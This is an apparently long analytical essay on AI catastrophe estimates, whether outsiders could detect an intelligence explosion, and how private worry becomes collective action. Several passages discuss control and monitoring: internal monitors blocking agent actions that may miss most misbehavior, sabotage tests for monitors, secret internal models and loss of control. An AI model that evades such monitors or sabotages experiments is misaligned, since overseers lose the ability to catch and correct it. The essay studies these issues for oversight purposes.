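Four of the five rows contain a figure near 10%, but almost every one measures something different. Hinton's estimate covers ten years and Ord's covers a hundred. If the risk were 10% in every decade, it would be about 65% over a century, because $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. But most people who worry about AI expect the risk to fall mainly in the years when AI overtakes people, which would make the two estimates closer. Even then, Ord's includes more outcomes than Hinton's, because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors.

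Yudkowsky's row covers only what would happen if somebody builds superhuman AI, and he gives no probability that anybody will. Christiano's even odds are also conditional, on developers building AI as quickly and easily as they can. Reporters often list such numbers alongside Hinton's, which makes the disagreement look larger than it may be.

### Ord's allowance for a response

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the century, from all causes, at about one in six. His figures are his best guesses about what will actually happen, so they allow for people taking the risks more seriously as the dangers become clearer. They would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and spending would stay where they were. He compares the risk to Russian roulette and suggests that humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but will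 probably remove one before pulling the trigger.

Taken literally, the image means that the risk without extra effort is about one in three, twice his published figure. He doesn't give a separate figure for AI without that effort, but if the same ratio applied, his 10% estimate for AI would rise to about 20%.

It could conceal much more. A single estimate of total risk is one equation with three unknowns. These three people, with invented views, would all give 10% in a survey:

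| | Risk without a response | Risk with a response | Chance of an effective response | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Ben | 20% | 5% | 67% | 10% |
| Chloe | 55% | 5% | 90% | 10% |

Ana thinks AI is moderately dangerous and expects little help from governments. Chloe thinks AI is more likely than not to end in catastrophe if left alone, but feels nearly sure that people will prevent this. Suppose a minister reads that all three put the risk at only 10% and cancels the response. Ana's estimate rises to 12%, and Chloe's to 55%. The minister was wrong to find Chloe's 10% reassuring, because it assumed that people would respond.

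A commenter on Hanania's article makes this point about real forecasts, arguing that some optimists must be assuming that governments will ban or seriously restrict AI. Their optimism is therefore not an argument against restrictions. Conversely, a pessimist who gives a total of 60% may think AI is extremely dangerous, or may simply have no faith in governments.

Researchers could avoid the confusion by asking for the two risks separately, and one large study has come close. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the rest of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. It covers 24 kinds of AI risk over five years and draws on 272 experts. They considered a business-as-usual scenario, in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and another in which they make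 "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to address them (quoted in *Unmitigated?*, 2026).

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. With pragmatic measures, meaning sensible and affordable steps, only a handful stayed above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power, but every risk stayed above 5%. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. This is apparently the business-as-usual figure, because the same list gives more than 10% for some risks that fell below 10% with pragmatic measures. If so, the experts thought these measures would cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by little more than half at best.

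This is the closest thing to survey evidence on $R_0$ and $R_1$, but it concerns much smaller disasters. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack might cause without any AI system seeking power. Cost-effective efforts are also a modest response. Christiano and others who call for a slowdown want a far more demanding one, and nobody asked these experts what that would achieve.

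An audience at a public event at Harvard answered a question closer to $R_0$ alone. The organisers used the 2023 wording from Grace and colleagues but added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the added word as one possible reason. It also lists the gap of more than two years, the multiple-choice format, and the kind of person who attends an event about AI risk, which may well explain more of the difference. To separate these causes, a survey would have to randomly assign the two wordings to similar people. Such a survey would be cheap, and we would learn more from it about the value of a response than from another general survey.

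### Objections to the numbers, and replies

Gulf News reports that Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls percentages like Hubinger's "absolutely unscientific". LeCun calls them gut feelings, and Hinton has said that anybody who gives such a probability, himself included, is making "a wild guess". In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) considers predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, and objects most to their certainty.

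They are right that no count of past cases lies behind the figures, and that no experiment could check them in time. But people still have to decide what to do, and a decision to carry on also assumes that the risk is tolerable. Without numbers, they would have only words to describe that risk. In September, Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). One reader might take this to mean 2% and another 40%, and they could argue without noticing the difference. That month, he also put the one-year risk at 4%, which was no better founded than the phrase but was specific enough for people to disagree with.

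Klainerman's complaint about certainty has most force against Yudkowsky. It has little against Hinton, who expresses his uncertainty by choosing 10%.

Sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem for these estimates. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, and their estimates were about 750,000 times lower, at roughly 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) uses this result to criticize the institute's later panel. Neither format is neutral. A person who thinks a risk is very small may write 1% because it looks like a small percentage, while examples of rare accidents can prompt people to give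 similarly low odds.

Experts' estimates can be inconsistent. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower version of the extinction question, limited to cases where people can't control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general, even though the broader question includes every case covered by the narrower one. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, but didn't expect all occupations to be automatable until 2098. The people who ran the survey don't know why these dates are 56 years apart.

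Not every change of wording matters so much, though. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to all three versions of its 2024 extinction question, the mean was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version alone. Researchers who think in percentages seem to give fairly stable averages. That makes the surveys useful for following one question over time, as long as nobody treats the average itself as a measurement of the risk, since a stable average can still be wrong.

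Estimates also depend on who answers, as Müller and Bostrom found when they surveyed four groups. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 24%, and attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI gave it 18%. The most-cited AI researchers gave it 8%, and members of a Greek association of AI researchers gave it 6%. A headline writer could truthfully present any of these figures as the view of experts. Selection can also have less obvious effects, since people who choose a career in AI may be unusually hopeful about the technology, and people who answer a long questionnaire about its dangers may be unusually worried.

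Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, thinks critics underestimate how sound the method is, and defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is some evidence against a strong bias in who responded, but it can't rule one out, because how worried researchers are may be unrelated to their country or career stage.

In the 2024 survey, 51% of 1,489 researchers, or about 760 people, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have said zero, those 760 published AI researchers would still make up just under 4% of those invited. The survey therefore leaves little doubt that the worry extends well past a few outspoken insiders, though it doesn't show that the typical AI researcher shares it. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers,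 which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about disinformation.

Agreement on a number can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question, the models' typical answer matched the one that human experts most often quote. Developers train these models on what people have written, so the result doesn't independently confirm the experts' estimate. Experts also read one another, and some who answer 10% may have learned that it is the respectable answer.

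### What a better chance of responding is worth

If greater recognition raises the chance of an effective response from $q$ to $q'$, and leaves everything else alone, the total risk falls by

$$(q' - q)(R_0 - R_1).$$

All the inputs in the next table are illustrations, not estimates. In every row, the chance of an effective response rises by 30 percentage points.

| Outlook | Risk without a response | Risk with a response | Chance of an effective response | Total risk |
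|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50% | 15% | 30% → 60% | 39.5% → 29% |
| Sceptical | 2% | 1% | 30% → 60% | 1.7% → 1.4% |
| Pessimistic, but hopeful about a response | 95% | 20% | 10% → 40% | 87.5% → 65% |
| Pessimistic about a response as well | 95% | 90% | 10% → 40% | 94.5% → 93% |

Public recognition would raise humanity's chance of survival by 10.5 percentage points on the worried person's estimates and by 22.5 on the hopeful pessimist's. It would add only 1.5 points on the estimates of the person who thinks almost nothing would help, even though this person is the most frightened of the four.

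The sceptic gains only 0.3 percentage points. If the catastrophe is extinction, that gain amounts to 24 million of eight billion lives on average, so a sceptic could reasonably support measures with small drawbacks. The same sceptic could also reasonably reject a long slowdown, because delaying new medicines leads to deaths, and these might outnumber the lives saved by such a small gain.

The table also shows how much more likely an effective response would have to become before the odds were good. On the worried person's figures, halving the total risk, from 39.5% to just under 20%, would require raising the chance of an effective response from 30% to about 86%. On the hopeful pessimist's figures, catastrophe remains more likely than not until that chance passes 60%.

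## Whether outsiders would know that it was happening

Nobody can respond in time to an intelligence explosion they don't know about, and the staff of an AI company would be the first people able to notice one. Even they might not be able to say when it started, because AI systems could take over a little more of the research each month without any month looking very different from the one before.

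Much of this would happen out of sight, because companies use new models internally before they release them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for company researchers, policy experts and forecasters. One participant, a company employee, was using internal AI tools to build about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. The participants disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but most thought it possible. The report warns that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company.

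Companies also disclose less about the models they do release. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the most capable models are now the least transparent, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish basic facts such as dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest systems.

### Would companies keep their best models to themselves?

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) put this question to 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. The 25 included seven people at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, and nine academics. The team invited 182 people, whom they found through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, so the sample isn't random. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research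 as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. In the detailed results, only half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use. A fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on things like the company or the government. Both counts could be right, since a company can keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker version. But Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted the transcripts into these categories, and nobody measured how often a second reader would have agreed.

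The most common reason people gave for expecting secrecy, in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, people pointed out that chips serving customers can't also do research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. As a reason to doubt that companies would keep a model secret, people in 10 interviews mentioned the need for revenue and investment, which are hard to attract with a product nobody can see.

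Until recently, market pressure seems to have pushed companies to release their best models soon after building them. Most of the researchers interviewed in 2025 for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public's. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that makes training data for AI programmers, said of the idea that companies were hiding better models, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Tom Davidson of Forethought believed this could change once AI systems did most of a company's research. Market pressure might therefore stop forcing releases at about the time an intelligence explosion began.

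The public could also fall further behind without any change in policy. If AI progressed at ten times its present pace, three months of testing before each release would leave the public behind by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

### Arguments against waiting and against secrecy

In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't afford to wait and see, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. They note that a chimpanzee's brain is much like a human's but about a quarter of the size, and that someone comparing the two would have struggled to tell which species would go to the Moon. AI may have similar thresholds, and engineers can't predict a new system's specific abilities before running it. Yudkowsky and Soares see a decent chance that development will get out of control once AI can automate all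 AI research, which could happen quietly in a laboratory without any warning shot.

This is a good argument against demanding proof before acting, but it is less useful for deciding when to act, because it would have applied equally well ten years ago. The comparison with brains also leaves out that developers constantly test their models, while nobody was testing our ancestors for early signs of engineering ability. Tests can give warning if the dangerous abilities grow gradually and somebody is measuring the right ones. If an ability appears suddenly in a system that is already running, the warning may come too late.

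Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would leave a small group of insiders, with rivals close behind them, to judge whether their systems were aligned. Outside scientists who might catch a mistake would have nothing to examine. The insiders would also gain enormous power while the public and most of the government didn't know there was anything to object to.

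The case for secrecy is mostly about security. A rival can imitate a released model by training another model on its answers (distillation), and thieves and hostile governments can learn from published methods. Some models may also be too dangerous to release because they could help hackers or people trying to make weapons.

A company could meet many of these concerns by guarding its models and methods while disclosing how capable its best internal system is, how much research AI does, and what has gone wrong. That would let outsiders know that an explosion was under way. It wouldn't fully answer Kokotajlo, because scientists can't check a system's alignment from a summary, and even a summary could encourage rivals by showing that automated research works. Some outsiders would still need confidential access to the systems themselves.

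### What people can measure, and who has the data

| Measure | Who holds the data | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | The company, in its code, agent logs and staff messages | Whatever the company publishes |
| Speed-up due to AI | The company, or researchers who run a controlled trial | Company estimates and a few trials |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Independent testers, for models they can use | Published scores |
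| Use of computing power | The company | Estimates from spending, and some disclosures under European law |
| Incidents | The company, and sometimes the victim | What either of them notices and reports |

Task length is the easiest of these for outsiders to track, but the tests are struggling to keep up with the models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited METR's finding that an Anthropic model could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic also argued that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Existing tests mostly cover programming and running experiments. Toner and colleagues knew of none for generating research ideas or setting a research programme's direction, which are the last abilities that full automation would need.

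Speed-up is harder to measure because people misjudge it. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate their own productivity.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics and assesses how hard each would be to collect and how reluctant companies would be to share it. One of the easiest to collect is computing costs as a share of all research spending, which should rise as AI takes over work from people. A company that spends $1 billion on staff and $3 billion on computing has a share of 75%. If its computing bill triples, the share rises to 90%. The metric can't show whether the extra money paid for AI systems doing research or for one large training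 run, so it works best alongside a breakdown of how the company uses its chips.

That breakdown is among the most sensitive data on the list, because rivals could learn a company's strategy from it. Records of how AI influences major decisions, such as whether to start a training run, are equally sensitive. The paper therefore recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Other metrics measure how well people can supervise the work. Companies could instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments and count how often their monitors catch it, or track how many mistakes in AI-written code get past human reviewers.

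Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that most of their metrics describe automation that has already happened. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate how much they have automated to avoid regulation. More seriously, one remaining human task, such as choosing the direction of research, could hold back progress even after AI had taken over everything else. Automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically while the metrics hardly changed.

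### Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. On more than 90% of the work, it either led or did large parts under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

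Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster. Although Claude took part in nearly everything, Anthropic did not believe it had sustained twice the pace it would have had without AI.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains how both findings can be true. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

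$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. If this 26% instead went five times faster, another 64% went one and a half times faster with Claude's help, and the last 10% didn't change, the overall speed-up would be about 1.7. The shares are approximate, the speed-up for each is invented, and the calculation treats the index as a share of working time, which it may not be. Still, some parts of the work do seem to be speeding up more than others. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

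By the same formula, even a small rise in the index could be cause for concern. Unless a shortage of chips or something else held it back, research would go ten times as fast if AI did 90% of the work instantly, and a hundred times as fast if the index rose nine percentage points to 99%.

Experts can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. At the Georgetown workshop, people who expected slow progress could point out that AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, and those who expected fast progress could answer that the software tools were poor and somebody would soon fix them. Experts could disagree in the same way about the human bottleneck at Anthropic, which could last for years or disappear when a better model can review code reliably.

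Outsiders have to take these figures largely on trust. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. If the models overrate Claude's role by the same amount every month, the level is wrong but the rise is still informative. But part of the rise could come from staff recording Claude's contributions more carefully. A company may also want a high number to impress investors, or a low one to keep regulators away.

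Anthropic's monitoring figures have a similar weakness. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 of their decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, so people see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts. The low block and flag rates could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss most of their misbehavior.

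On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI's claim is about what a system can do, while Anthropic's index measures how much work a system does, so comparing them doesn't show which company is closer to full automation.

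### Evaluators, reporting duties and whistleblowers

Field and colleagues report that almost all their participants favoured measures to increase transparency, and that five clearly preferred such measures to red lines, which are limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One participant worried that the more precisely people define a red line, the less it has to do with the danger they had in mind. A reporting rule can have the same problem if companies have to report only one number.

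Embedded evaluators could see far more than the index. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed people from several outside organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its own staff get. They could compare the index with the records behind it, try the best internal model, and notice within days if the company moved many of its chips to automated research. The public would learn about such a move quickly only if the evaluators were free to publish it. A company can restrict what evaluators examine, as OpenAI did in the inquiry into the July attack. Evaluators may also hesitate to embarrass a company that can dismiss them.

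Reporting duties are slower, but they don't depend on a company's goodwill. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An acceleration without an accident wouldn't count as an incident. Toner and colleagues note that the early transparency laws don't focus on how much of their AI research companies have automated. The Tribune's *Anthropic flags AI systems' 'self-improvement'; bats for greater transparency* reports that Anthropic has proposed that governments require risk reports from AI companies. Such a law could fill this gap if the reports had to cover automation.

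Quarterly reports would keep outsiders well informed at first, but badly informed as progress sped up. Suppose a company publishes its figures a month after each quarter ends, and its software improves as in the earlier example of a fast loop, where $r$ is 1.5 and the first doubling takes three months. The software would improve by a factor of about 1.5 in the month before the second-quarter report came out, and by a factor of about 4.5 in the month before the fourth-quarter report.

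A whistleblower can reveal a problem in a day, including things that reporting forms don't cover, such as pressure to leave something out of a report. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have good reason to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. A programmer who merely notices that research is going three times faster might not meet either condition. Whistleblowing is also less likely on more secret projects, because fewer people know about them and the company can more easily work out who talked.

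### Signs that it had begun

The most direct sign would be a lasting increase in how fast AI software improves. Researchers can track how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed score on a test. If that amount had been falling to a third of its previous level each year and then began falling to a tenth, new ideas would seem to be coming much faster. But larger training runs can create the same impression, a problem that also affects past estimates of $r$. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in small runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

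A growing gap between a company's internal models and its public ones would also be suspicious, though a company may delay a release to run safety tests or because it can't serve the model cheaply. Outsiders might not notice the gap, since customers who get regular updates to a weaker model may not realise that a much stronger one exists.

Companies might stop hiring junior engineers, or lay them off. But people can become more valuable just before full automation, when all other work depends on the few tasks that only they can do. The number of researchers could keep rising until very late, so continued hiring isn't good evidence that full automation is far off.

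A rise in known incidents could mean that agents are doing more work with less supervision, or that companies are looking harder. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta checked their own systems and found breaches they hadn't known about. The count of known incidents would have jumped when the companies looked, even though some of the breaches had happened earlier.

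The strongest sign would be that people had stopped choosing which experiments to run. A company could measure this by comparing how much computing power it gives to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people. Outsiders would need the company's records to see the change, and it might come only shortly before full automation.

Several signs appearing together would be stronger evidence than any one of them, unless they shared an innocent cause. An enormous training run could raise computing's share of research spending, leave fewer chips for customers and delay the next release. Outsiders could tell this apart from an explosion only if they knew whether the chips were training one new model or running thousands of automated researchers, and the company would know that long before anyone else.

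## How private worry becomes shared recognition

People who see signs of an intelligence explosion may still do nothing if everyone around them seems calm. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that this would happen as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, approached. He wrote that there is no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning that no event short of a working AGI will make it common knowledge that the time to act has come. He expected many warning signs, but thought people could always argue about whether they meant AGI was near.

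Yudkowsky pointed out that even inventors can fail to see their own inventions coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and he did it himself three years later. These cases show that an expert can believe something is far off until shortly before it happens, but Yudkowsky picked them with hindsight, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts make this mistake.

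The essay also contains a test for anyone who thinks AGI is too uncertain to justify some measure. Would you support the measure if everyone else accepted your own probability of AGI arriving soon and agreed that the measure was the right response to it? If so, you were hesitating because of what other people think, not because of uncertainty about AI.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky based his argument on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and in five of these groups nobody reported it.

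If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting it, as they did alone, at least one would do so in

$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%$$

of groups. The actual figure was 38%. A textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, adds that students working alone noticed the smoke in about 5 seconds, while in groups it took over 20 seconds for anyone to notice. After four minutes, somebody had reported it in only one of the eight groups.

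The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone is privately unsure, tries to look calm, and takes the calm of the others as a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky emphasises embarrassment, but Grace (2021), in a reply to his essay, notes that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different account, in which people fail to see a danger when those around them are relaxed. Students who stayed in the room said they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Embarrassment can't easily explain an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, in which people reacted less to an emergency when they knew others were aware of it, even though the others couldn't see how they reacted.

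The two accounts suggest different remedies. If embarrassment keeps AI researchers quiet, they need a way to speak without looking foolish. If they have concluded from their colleagues' calm that there is little to fear, they need to learn what those colleagues think in private.

Other research suggests that the effect weakens when the danger is plain. *The unresponsive bystander* (2005) found that the presence of another bystander made people less likely to help someone in a mild emergency, but made little difference in a very dangerous one. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, quotes a study of video recordings from several countries in which bystanders usually intervened in real fights, and were more likely to when more people were around. A fight is much less ambiguous than smoke, so the smoke experiment is a good guide to how people respond to AI only while they can reasonably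 disagree about what they are seeing. Yudkowsky expects such disagreement to remain possible almost until the end.

### How concern grows without an alarm

Grace doubts that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky says. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a real alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily once someone in a safety vest told them to go. She thinks alarms mostly help by alerting people who haven't noticed a fire. They also give people a reason to leave that they can cite instead of their own nervousness.

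She thinks concern usually builds in small steps. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each remark makes the next one less awkward. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. She cites the ozone layer, which a few scientists already worried that certain chemicals were damaging. The US National Academy of Sciences supported their hypothesis in 1976, and national bans on some uses of the chemicals followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, also began with a small number of scientists. It led to a conference at Asilomar in California, although other scientists objected until the end.

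Her examples are good evidence that people can act without an alarm, but not all of them show people acting quickly. The international treaty to protect the ozone layer came in 1987, 13 years after two chemists published the hypothesis. The Asilomar conference met in 1975, about a year and a half after biologists first published their worries, and only one small profession had to agree. If an intelligence explosion leaves 17 months, a process like Asilomar might just be fast enough, but one like the ozone treaty would be far too slow.

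One of Yudkowsky's predictions has failed. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep writing articles arguing against worry about extinction until the last piece of AGI was in place. Instead, in May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is the gradual change Grace describes. But his main prediction, that no sign would settle the argument, has been right so far. AI researchers' estimates of the risk still varied enormously in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024.

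Grace also observes that somebody has to build a fire alarm and decide in advance what people should do when it rings. A cautious rule is easy to write years before an emergency because it doesn't make its author look frightened. The same is true of laws that take effect when a measurement crosses a limit. A minister who halts a training run because it crossed a limit set two years earlier is following a procedure and doesn't have to defend a hunch.

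### Private belief and public knowledge

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies create common knowledge, because everyone who attends can see that everyone else has received the same information. He also found that companies selling things people want partly because others have them, such as a new kind of computer, paid more per viewer to advertise on very popular television programmes. Super Bowl viewers who see an advertisement for the computer know that millions of others have just seen it too.

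Suppose 70 of a parliament's 100 members are privately afraid of an intelligence explosion, but each of them thinks only 20 are. A bill to slow AI development needs 51 votes, and nobody wants to be seen supporting a bill that fails. A researcher writes privately to every member with the true number. Each worried member now knows there are 70 of them, but doesn't know that the others got the same letter. She may think they still believe the number is 20, so she expects them to stay silent and does the same. If the speaker reads the number aloud in the chamber, the bill can pass without any member changing her mind about AI.

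Some researchers want AI companies to send confidential reports to governments. Officials could learn from these reports that AI research is accelerating, but they wouldn't know how many others had read them or been alarmed. Publishing even a short summary would make it easier for officials to act together.

The economist Timur Kuran explained how opinions stay hidden in the first place. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he described "preference falsification", in which people misrepresent what they want because honesty would cost them friends, jobs or worse. Speaking honestly has a value to person $i$, say $b_i$, and a cost $c(n)$ that falls as the number $n$ of people already speaking rises. The person speaks once

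$$b_i > c(n).$$

Outsiders can't observe $b_i$, so they can't tell how close a silent population is to speaking out. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everybody. In a survey in East Germany a few months later, about three quarters of people said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and many of them had probably disliked the regime for years.

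The AI executives Coxon describes, who express fear only in private, would be an example of preference falsification. But people can also profess a fear they don't have when their friends or customers approve of it. Grace notes that concerns often become signs of political loyalty, so that one side expects its members to be alarmed and the other expects its members to scoff. Once that happens, public statements from either side become less reliable evidence of what people think.

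### Granovetter's crowd, and the insider who speaks first

The effect a few honest people can have on a silent group depends on who is ready to follow them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with a threshold of 1 to join, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 people riot.

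Now change the threshold of the second person from 1 to 2. The first person breaks a window, nobody has a threshold of 1, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey of the two crowds would find practically no difference between them. More generally, let $F(n)$ be the number of people with thresholds of $n$ or less. The crowd stops growing at the first $n$ for which

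$$F(n) = n.$$

In the original crowd, $F(n)$ is always one more than $n$ until everyone has joined. In the altered crowd, $F(1) = 1$.

If the rioters in the altered crowd were instead 100 employees of an AI company, and the action were saying publicly that the company is going too fast, one person would speak and 99 would stay silent. But if an employee with a threshold of 50 quarreled with her manager and spoke out anyway, two people would be speaking. That would be enough for the two employees with thresholds of 2, and before long all 100 would have spoken. A modest change in the law could have the same effect. If better protection for whistleblowers lowered every threshold above zero by one, all 100 would speak even without the quarrel.

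An insider's statement can therefore matter far more than one person's opinion normally would, but only if somebody else is almost ready to speak. If nobody's threshold is between 2 and 30, a second speaker prompts nobody else to speak. People thinking of speaking out can't know whether others are almost ready. They might reasonably take the risk if a failed attempt would do them little harm, or they could quietly ask colleagues first.

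Resigning can make the chain harder to start. Suppose the ten employees with the lowest thresholds in the original group leave one by one over two years without saying why. The lowest threshold left is 10, so nobody speaks, and the company looks more united than before. If an employee leaves and explains the decision publicly, as Coxon did, former colleagues might still count that person as a speaker, but they may give less weight to someone who no longer has a career there to lose.

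Conditional promises can help when too few people will speak first to bring in the rest. Suppose five employees would voice a worry publicly regardless of what others did, and 30 more would do so if at least 20 others did. On their own, only the five would speak. But if someone collects signatures for an open letter and promises to publish it only if at least 25 people sign, all 35 can sign, because each knows that the letter will appear with at least 24 other names or not at all. This works only if the employees trust the collector and really are worried.

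In this model, a sudden wave of insiders speaking out is also weak evidence that they have learned something new, because a single resignation may have started it without anyone's beliefs changing. For the same reason, silence isn't good evidence that insiders are calm. A false alarm could spread through the same thresholds as a true one, so somebody still has to check whether the danger is real.

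People also have higher thresholds for actions by which they stand to lose more. After the 2023 statement, an executive could call extinction a serious risk without seeming eccentric. An executive who proposed stopping a profitable training run risked much more, and a person could sign the statement while waiting for dozens of others to propose a stop first. Agreement about the danger can therefore become common knowledge while everyone still thinks they would be alone in acting on it.

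### Would small incidents wake people up or dull them?

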